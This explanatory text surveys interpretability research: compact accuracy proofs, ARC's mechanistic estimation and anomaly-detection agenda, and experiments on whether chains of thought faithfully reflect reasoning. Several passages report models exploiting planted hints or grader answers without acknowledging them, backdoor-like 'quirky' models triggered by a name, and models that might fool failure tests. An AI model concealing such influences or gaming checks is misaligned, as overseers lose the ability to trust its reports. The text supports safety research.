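A compact proof establishes a minimum accuracy, called a bound, with fewer operations than brute force. It consists of a mathematical argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this kind, and a record of running that program on one model's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so the number of operations is a good measure of the proof's length. A bound of 0 percent is the opposite extreme from brute force, since it takes no work to prove but is useless, or "vacuous".

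Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by using what they had learned about how the models work. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Given 17, 40, 41 and 3, the head gives about 77 percent of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so 41 gets the highest score.

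The first way to reduce the work uses the fact that attention mixes numbers by weighted averaging. Roughly speaking, several smaller numbers together can't push the model further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. If the model is right on all the lists of this kind that correspond to an input, it must be right on that input too. This reduces the number of cases from 64⁴ to the order of 64³, or 262,144. The program also calculates tables for the separate parts of the model once and reuses them, so each case takes little work. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

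Checking pairs of values instead of triples reduces the computation further. The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. One simple pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the attended number, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern in the table. The program can therefore use the simple pattern and calculate an upper limit on the error from ignoring the rest. It can also treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case, using the worst case among them. The researchers tried 100 variations on these "sub-cubic" proofs, bringing the total to 102 strategies.

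| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (1.4 × 10¹⁴) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| A poor sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the number of operations by a further factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The models themselves are equally accurate throughout.

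Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof needs that its explanation doesn't supply. Brute force needs all 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, which is 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs about 2¹⁴ and the best sub-cubic one about 2¹³. Proofs that left less unexplained were generally shorter. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually stronger for models that matched the simple attention pattern more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore recommend using compact proofs to grade explanations, since the strength of the guarantee reflects accuracy and the length of the proof reflects simplicity.

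The table includes only the computation needed to use an explanation, not the researchers' work in finding it. But that work covered all 151 models, since the same strategies applied to each. Brute force also takes much more computation than testing a few thousand random inputs, which would give a close estimate of the accuracy but wouldn't prove it.

### How small errors weaken a proof

A proof must allow for the worst case in everything its explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that uses the most damaging replacement values. The resulting bound can be far below the real accuracy, because the worst cases may never occur together.

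Suppose a total has two parts that both depend on the same number y. When y is 1, the parts are 10 and 0, and when y is 2, they are 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but a program that saves time by finding the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by averaging one part for each y and moving that average into the other part before finding the minimums. Here, this gives the correct total of 10. In their sub-cubic proof, it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same number of operations.

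They had no such remedy for errors that build up when matrices are multiplied. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Replacing the finished table with its simple pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying each of the four matrices first would take less computation, and each of those errors is small too, but the proof must then assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound trivial.

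Real errors mostly cancel. If we add 100 errors that are each randomly +1 or −1, the total is usually around 10 in size, but the worst case is 100. To use the smaller figure, a proof must show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no explanation of this is short enough for people to read. This obstacle differs from irreducibility because a short proof fails even though the model does something simple that people understand well. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

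### Proofs for arithmetic and permutations

The models that find the largest number have no MLPs, which are usually the harder part to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with the MLP in clock-arithmetic networks. Nanda and colleagues had found the angles but hadn't explained how the MLP's neurons turn them into the right scores. Zhong and colleagues later described the MLP's behaviour in one version of the network by trying every input. As the 2024 paper points out, a description made this way is as large as what it describes, so it compresses nothing.

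According to the paper, the MLP performs numerical integration, which finds the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron gives the height of one rectangle, at its own angle, and the output weights give the widths. The sum is close to the exact area, which has a simple formula. A program can calculate an upper limit on the difference without trying every pair of numbers, in time proportional to the number of weights.

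In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to settle a dispute between two research groups over how trained networks combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, which make 14,400 pairs. For each pair, the network has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing both.

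Wu and colleagues found a structure that both groups had missed. The weights contain a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced ones, and applying a permutation only swaps these vectors with one another. Because of this symmetry, one calculation covers many pairs. Their program works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer beats the others in the idealised version.
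3. Calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count a pair as correct only if the difference is too small to change the winner.

The guarantee is true even if the explanation is wrong, but then the differences are large and the guaranteed accuracy is low. The proof ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. The researchers couldn't get a useful bound from the two earlier explanations. For the other 55 percent, the new explanation may be incomplete, or the program may set the bound too low.

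### Guarantees for language models

Researchers wrote each of these proofs by hand for a single task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a procedure that could in principle generate a proof for any model with a crosscoder, a network that rebuilds the activity at many layers from one shared list of features. The paper tests the idea on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories.

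The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.01. After four layers the limit is 0.15, but after 80 layers it is about 10²². Real errors would rarely grow so fast, but the proof has no way to rule it out.

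The new error is large too. The proof stays short by assuming that one feature determines each neuron's activity and counting the other features' contributions as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30 percent of the total on average. An extra training penalty raised this share to 80 percent but also increased the reconstruction error by 20 percent. The procedure gives useful bounds for individual MLP layers, but the bound for the whole model is still vacuous. The paper predicts that better bounds will generally need longer proofs.

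Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for a weaker guarantee than proof that a model is accurate. They prove a bound on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can differ from the part of the model it imitates. Like the certificates that Hadad and colleagues produced for circuits, theirs cover a region of inputs around one example, in this case a sentence and its paraphrases.

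An explanation of one prompt may not hold for a paraphrase of it. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about cultivating a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a small change of wording they concerned workplace culture. In GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left about 11 of the 20 strongest features in place on average, and rephrasing the whole sentence left about 5. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 18 and 14. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's most likely next token changed for 21 percent of the single-word replacements.

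Ladner and Althoff could certify fairly small differences in GPT-2's early layers, but only larger ones in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger errors in the later layers, so overly cautious proofs don't fully explain the increase. Retraining one autoencoder with the certificates in mind reduced the certified limit by about 90 percent, but even then only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place. Their verifier can't yet follow a set of paraphrases through the whole model, so at each layer they start again from the activity that the paraphrases produce there. The certificates therefore apply to single layers, not to the path from prompt to output.

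## Estimates made from a network's structure instead of by running it

A proof of a network's accuracy has to assume that small errors add up in the worst possible way, which is why short proofs often guarantee little. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the AlgZoo networks, settles for estimates, which can be wrong. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided that an algorithm can use it to predict the network's average behaviour. By this standard, an explanation is complete if its predictions are at least as accurate as estimates made by running the network with the same amount of computation.

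### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC wants to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a program that marks each of an AI model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or harmless (0). The average mark over all inputs is the probability of a catastrophe, and the developer could train the model to reduce it. The usual way to estimate this average is sampling: running the model on random inputs and averaging the marks. But if a catastrophe happens on one input in a billion, a million runs will almost certainly show none.

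In ARC's example, the program marks an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating this only by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could instead estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the results, using about 3 × 10⁶ runs in total.

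Using so few runs works only if the conditions are independent. If the third condition always holds when the first two do, the real probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. Knowledge that the conditions are independent has to come from the model's structure. ARC expects the structure in real networks to be much more complicated than this, and in general too complicated for people to understand fully.

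### Deduction instead of samples

ARC calls an estimate of the average mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure, though ARC has no formal definition of the term. Sampling is inductive, because it relies on untested inputs behaving like the tested ones.

Suppose a network takes 100 yes-or-no values as input, and a crude analysis of its structure gives an average output of 0. We run it on 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, because it would use 1 for the inputs we ran and keep the estimate of 0 for the others, since the analysis gives no structural reason to expect 1 from them too.

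That answer looks absurd, and it is wrong if the network always returns 1. But ARC believes that in this case there must be a short explanation, and it wants the estimator to need that explanation to give the right answer. An estimator that could use samples would often be right without explaining the result.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, which ARC also tests with the AlgZoo networks, is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. A first version of it uses these symbols:

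- M is the network's architecture and θ is its list of parameters. M_θ(x) is the number that the network outputs on input x.
- E_x[M_θ(x)] is the average output over all inputs, which we want to know.
- π is the explanation. Its length is at most a constant times the number of parameters, written |π| ≤ O(|θ|).
- G is the estimator, an algorithm that receives θ, π and a tolerance ε.

The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π, such that G is mechanistic and meets two conditions for every ε above zero:

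running time of G ≤ O((1/ε²) × running time of M_θ)

(G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var_x[M_θ(x)]

Var is the variance of the output, a measure of how much it differs between inputs. Both limits come from sampling. Averaging the outputs of 1/ε² random runs takes that much time and has an expected squared error of ε²Var. If ε is 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error is 0.01 × √0.25, or 0.005. The estimator can therefore use as much computation as about 10,000 forward passes, and its typical error must be at most 0.005.

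ARC supports the conjecture by arguing that any departure from a naive estimate has either a structural cause or a random one. Suppose a naive analysis gives an average of 0.50 for a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. The cause may be that several parts of the network use the same inputs, so their outputs are correlated. An explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can then correct for it without running the network.

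Alternatively, the output may depend only on the first 10 inputs, and the network may output 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. The explanation can still include the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant. The estimator can then try all 1,024 combinations, which takes less time than 10,000 samples.

The second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. If the estimator has time to check only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, it has to treat the rest as evenly split, and its error is only somewhat smaller than that of 512 random samples. ARC expects a much larger advantage in trained networks because they have more structure.

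The conjecture is very ambitious. For example, it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules of chess and the weaknesses in each network's strategy.

### An explanation that only names the answer

The first version of the conjecture has a loophole. The explanation π could be just the average, and the estimator could copy it. This would meet the limits on length, time and error without describing the network.

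To close the loophole, ARC divides the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to estimate the average over x for a context chosen at random. For a network that plays a board game, c might be an opening position and x the random choices in the rest of the game. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values. The explanation has no room for 10³⁰ answers, so it has to contain something that helps with contexts in general. The condition on the error becomes

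E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

where E_c is the average over contexts. Because the limit applies to the average, the estimator can be badly wrong about a few contexts if it is accurate enough on the others.

### Finding the explanation during training

An explanation that exists but takes longer than the age of the universe to find would be useless. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a string of random bits s, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, into the parameters θ. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same bits into an explanation π, with

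running time of E ≤ O(running time of T)

In practice, E would run alongside training and extend the explanation each time training changed the network. If E took as long as T, developers would need twice as much computation as for training alone. ARC thinks avoiding a catastrophe would easily justify the extra computation.

Under this version of the conjecture, finding the explanation takes at most a constant times as much computation as training, the explanation's length is at most a constant times the number of parameters, and using it takes about as much computation as equally accurate sampling. But even a rough estimate, with ε at 0.1, can take as much computation as 100 forward passes, so the conjecture offers no saving to someone who wants to know a model's output for a single prompt. Explanations could save computation on questions about many inputs, especially questions about rare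 events.

The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An explaining algorithm that had access to the search can report the high average but can't give a short proof of it. If the estimator had to verify such claims, ARC thinks it might need up to |θ| times more computation, where |θ| is the network's number of parameters, such as 70 billion. ARC prefers to rely on how the explanation was found, so an error in the explaining algorithm could go unnoticed.

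*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to apply these methods to a powerful AI system. Developers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. They would then train the model to reduce that estimate. In principle, this could work even if nobody had ever seen the model fail.

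### Passing distributions through the layers

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights, the kind networks have before training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs, which have no attention layers, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Their method estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input.

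The method is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants of a layer are the average values of its neurons. The second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which describe how much each neuron varies and how strongly pairs of neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution is from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

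1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Here each variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. Update the cumulants for the multiplication by the layer's weights, using an exact formula.
3. Update them for the nonlinear function. This step is approximate, because it replaces the function with a series of polynomials and drops the later terms.
4. Repeat for each layer, and return the first-order cumulant of the output.

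A tiny network shows where the errors come from. Let A and B be the outputs of two neurons that apply ReLU to independent standard normal inputs. Each output has an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The next neuron computes ReLU(2A − B). The sum 2A − B has an average of 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.40 and a variance of 4 × 0.34 + 0.34 = 1.70. A second-order estimate treats this sum as normally distributed and gives an average output of about 0.74. The exact answer is about 0.65. The estimate is too high because A and B are each exactly zero half of the time, so the sum is far from normal.

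Higher-order cumulants can correct part of this error. Wide layers also help, because each neuron adds up many inputs, and such sums are usually close to normally distributed. But the tables of cumulants grow quickly with order. At a width of 256, a full table has 65,536 entries at second order, about 17 million at third and over 4 billion at fourth.

Wu and colleagues proved that the basic method matches sampling, up to constant factors, for random networks of any fixed depth as the width n grows. A faster version stores the large tables in compressed form. For very wide networks, it reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, as long as the required error is small enough. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions, and the researchers tested ReLU and others experimentally.

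### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to fourth order. They compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion random inputs. At a width of 256, the results depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Best cumulant methods, for the same number of operations as sampling |
|---|---|
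| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher than sampling once the method reaches fourth order |

Choosing evenly spread inputs gives more accurate averages than choosing inputs at random, so ordinary sampling isn't the strongest alternative to cumulant propagation. In these tests, evenly spread inputs improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, so cumulant propagation still did much better on the shallower networks.

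The results on rare events are more relevant to ARC's purpose. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's input was above 3, which made the average output a small probability. They gave the cumulant method about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes. An event much rarer than 1 in 5,695 will usually not appear in that many samples, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. The cumulant method had a relative error of under 30 percent for events 100 times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000. It remained better than every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

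The comparison counts arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because Wu and colleagues did not optimize their code. They expect that more engineering could fix this.

They also used the estimates to train a narrower network to imitate a small network with random weights. Gradient descent adjusted the narrower network to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked without running either network on any inputs, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, probably because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and training makes the weights less random.

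Other successes also involve random objects. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for problems such as estimating what share of all true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. These problems have no learned parameters, so the methods need no explanation π. A related problem is to estimate how often a random vector lies on the correct side of many randomly placed boundaries. ARC's method adds the boundaries one at a time and, after each, replaces the result with the best simple polynomial approximation. Like cumulant propagation, it keeps a short summary of the computation so far and discards the rest.

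### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a public contest to find better estimation methods for random networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that its own methods "break down as the depth grows". White-box methods look inside the network, but contestants could also use sampling. ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

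The first phase used networks of width 256 and depth 32, much deeper than those on which ARC had done well. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives the computing budget as 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough for about 65,000 ordinary forward passes. Much of the public information about the results comes from a participant's survey of the contest forum, *A technique census of Phase 1*, and from an update by jamesrahenry (2026) when the phase closed in August.

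Among the entries that contestants explained publicly, the best all ran the network. *A technique census of Phase 1* describes methods that passed cumulants or similar summaries through the layers as "closed as a competitor". The gain from ARC's third-order method shrank from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. One contestant found that an error in the estimated averages at one layer passes to the next at about full strength, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate.

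The successful methods did use some of the network's structure. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles the output, because ReLU has this property and the networks add no constants. The effect of the input vector's length is therefore easy to calculate exactly, and only its direction needs testing. Several contestants ran the network on about 66,000 evenly spread directions fixed in advance. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference with this approach. Other contestants skipped neurons that are almost always off and simplified the calculation for those that are almost always on.

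Mechanistic methods also improved during the contest. A team called Puffi replaced the huge fourth-order table with a small summary that it recalculated at each layer. jamesrahenry reports that this cut the squared error at depth 32 by 48 percent compared with ARC's fourth-order method, with roughly 1/200 of the computation. But the error was still about eight times that of the fixed directions on the same networks. The team had more success when it used a mechanistic estimate for an early layer to correct the result of running the network, which reduced the final error by about 18 percent.

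These findings come from contestants who chose to publish, and many of the highest-scoring ones did not. One author checked 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had better scores than the author's own. Two entries far ahead of the rest disappeared from the public ranking in the final rescoring, and no published technique explained their scores. When jamesrahenry wrote the update, the organisers had not yet announced results on held-out networks. Still, the public entries are evidence that nobody willing to describe their method had a competitive mechanistic one for deep, fairly narrow networks.

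The second phase, which closed on 17 October, used networks with a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16. These dimensions should suit cumulant propagation better, because Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error at order K is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. The ratio L/n was about 1/8 in the first phase and about 1/64 in the second, the same as in ARC's successful tests with four hidden layers. One early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combined a mechanistic estimate, weighted three quarters, with a sampling estimate, weighted one quarter, and reported a score about 25 percent better than its baseline.

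### A stronger conjecture that failed

ARC also tried to prove that mechanistic estimates can always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of these errors over every N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The stronger conjecture was that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which the corresponding sum is finite.

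This would have been useful because ARC can't define "mechanistic" precisely. Having a finite sum is a purely mathematical property, so researchers and AI systems could have searched for estimators that have it, hoping these would turn out to be mechanistic. ARC did find estimators with this property for several problems, including random logical formulas. But on 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture in which the estimator can only query the network's random parts, and they consider the main conjecture very likely false as well.

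The matching sampling principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, so the counterexample does not refute it. Hilton and colleagues describe the result as a small setback for the principle but a larger one for the hope of finding a simple formal substitute. The substitute was already imperfect, because using evenly spread inputs often gives a finite sum too, and ARC does not count that method as mechanistic. Without a definition of "mechanistic", the principle is hard to prove or refute, since people can disagree about whether a successful estimator qualifies.

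### From random weights to learned ones

A random network has no learned behaviour to explain. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares its results to the first step of a proof by induction, which establishes the starting case. The second step would be to show how to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

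Cumulant propagation relies on the low-order cumulants mattering most. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, for example by building a neuron that responds only when four inputs occur together. A table of all fourth-order cumulants is too large for a wide network, so the estimator would need information about which few entries to track. One idea is for the explanation to describe enough of the structure in the weights that they otherwise look like a random draw. The method could then treat the rest as random. ARC points out that this version of the idea could miss important structure that appears only after the network has done some computation on its weights.

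The closest ARC has come to trained networks is an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. Only its second layer of weights is trained, and the first stays random. The explanation consists of tables of numbers that describe how the output depends on combinations of inputs. ARC believes it can build these tables during training. In 2025, it was still working on how to calculate the average from them efficiently, except when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. This is still far from a transformer, in which training changes every layer.

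### Whether the usual reason covers this output

An average over many inputs doesn't explain a single output. ARC's main proposal for single outputs is mechanistic anomaly detection, which its founder, Paul Christiano, set out in 2022. It has three steps:

1. Collect cases in which the model behaves normally.
2. Find an explanation of why it behaves that way in those cases.
3. For a new output, check whether the same explanation covers it, and flag the output if it doesn't.

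ARC's standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. In training, whenever the system predicts an image of the diamond, the diamond is there. Later, a thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system would predict the same image, but for a different reason. The explanation of the training cases depends on the diamond being in the vault, so it wouldn't apply to this case.

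This is a new kind of contrastive question. We ask whether the model gave output A for the usual reason, rather than why it gave A and not B. The answer can be useful even if nobody understands the usual reason or the new one, which fits ARC's decision to do without readable explanations. But flagging an output as unusual doesn't identify the new reason, so it explains much less than a step-by-step account would.

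It is also hard to decide how different a reason must be before it counts as an anomaly. If the detector flags every change in the model's reasoning, it will raise constant false alarms, for example when the owners move the diamond to a new stand or install a brighter lamp. If it ignores unfamiliar reasons that seem similar to old ones, it may miss the photograph.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Other researchers had trained the "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. The detectors learned the models' internal activity in trusted cases and had to flag cases that differed. They worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think that such methods may be good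 enough when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

These detectors measure whether internal activity is unusual. They don't contain an explanation of normal behaviour, so their failures provide little evidence about whether ARC's full proposal could work. Their successes are also limited evidence for it, since a model's activity may look unusual just because the prompt contains an unusual name, even if the model reaches its answer in the normal way.

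### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's reply

In 2025 David Matolcsi, who had worked with ARC, published *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a critical series of posts on finding explanations, mechanistic anomaly detection and estimating low probabilities. All three are much harder for a network trained on real data than for one with random weights.

A language model's accuracy depends on the text people write as well as on its weights. The weights may lead it to predict that a clown will hold a balloon, but they can't show that this prediction usually matches what people write about clowns. Deducing the model's accuracy therefore also requires a description of human text, and a good enough description might be as complicated as the model itself. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem because their inputs came from a simple formula. They list handling inputs available only as a collection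 of examples as one of the key challenges for future work.

The same problem affects estimates of rare events. A failure that occurs on one in a billion ordinary prompts may be common among prompts written to cause it. An estimate of the probability of failure is therefore only as accurate as the description of the inputs. ARC hopes to search for the descriptions that make failure most likely, but this also requires a reliable test of what counts as a failure, and ARC acknowledges that a capable enough model might learn to fool such a test.

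Another worry is that a trained network might contain so many separate facts and special cases that any complete explanation would be far too long. Christiano replied in 2026 that he hoped a network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation of roughly a trillion parameters. That length is consistent with the limit in the matching sampling principle and vastly shorter than a list of every case. But a person reading one number per second would take about 32,000 years to finish. The explanation would also fail the standard of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who want an explanation's length to grow more slowly than the number of parameters.

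If ARC is right that training and explaining can proceed together, that length is plausible. Training stores everything the network has learned in a trillion numbers, and an explanation could record why each change to those numbers was useful as the change was made. The reply is less convincing about how much work it would take to find the explanation. Training can keep a change because it improved the results on some examples, without revealing why it did. An explaining algorithm would have to find the reason, which might take far more work than finding the change.

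Some of the objections may also be out of date. According to Winer, much of what ARC now considers central to its plan, including the use of advice gathered during training, emerged after Matolcsi's series. But nobody has yet used these methods to explain or estimate the behaviour of a trained large language model, and ARC says it is a long way from training the most capable models with them.

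## Explanations that models write in words

ARC gives up on explanations that people can read. Explanations that language models write in words have the opposite strength and weakness, because anyone can read them but they may not describe what the network did. They also take little work to produce. A 100-token explanation takes about 100 forward passes, and nobody has to label features or search for a circuit.

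A model can write its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and it can explain an answer afterwards if asked. Researchers can also train a second model to describe the first one's internal activity. Experiments on these explanations mostly use a low standard of completeness, in which the text only has to mention one factor known to have changed the answer or name one concept known to be present in the network.

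### How written steps can carry the computation

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can do one after another before it produces a token. The model can do more steps by writing down an intermediate result, which later passes can read. To work out 7 + 8 × 2, a model can write that 8 × 2 is 16, and then a later pass only has to add 7, so the written step is part of the computation. But the model could also compute 23 in the first pass and then write the same text, even though the written steps make no difference to the answer.

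Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. The answers depended on the written steps much more in some tasks than in others.

Extra text can help a model for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics without any written reasoning. The model got about 77 percent of the problems right. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt raised its score by about 12 percentage points. Presumably the model used the extra positions to do more computation on the problem, but a reader would see only the numbers.

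Many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable.

### Experiments with planted hints

If a question affects the answer only through the written steps, anything in the prompt that changes the answer should show up in those steps. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post, explains a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues as a test of this idea. They compared similar prompts that differed in some biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it. So the question must also influence the answer in a way that doesn't go through the written steps.

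In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic applied a similar test to reasoning models. Young later followed the same basic design:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. If the model switches to that option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The Anthropic team used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and a piece of grading code that contained the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. The team also trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards certain outputs, in a setting where using a hint earned the reward. The models learned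 to exploit the hints, but mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them, but the figure depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| What the hint says | Share of chains that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
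| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better.

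These figures are much higher than the earlier ones. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, for example, was 74.8 percent, nearly double the Anthropic team's. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. The choice of judge can change the rate considerably. For Qwen3.5-27B, one way of classifying the same chains gave 68 percent and another gave 99 percent.

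In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they know. However, the prompt asked the models to select one option and didn't ask for reasons, which may be why some left out the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer gets a much less complete explanation.

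Chains of thought can also be misleading when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary prompts. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. Those arguments can't both reflect a consistent judgement about the rivers. Reasoning models were more faithful than others on such tests, but not entirely faithful.

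### When a model needs the written steps

A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing about it, because the hint takes no reasoning to understand. If a task is too hard to do without written steps, the model must do much of its reasoning in those steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

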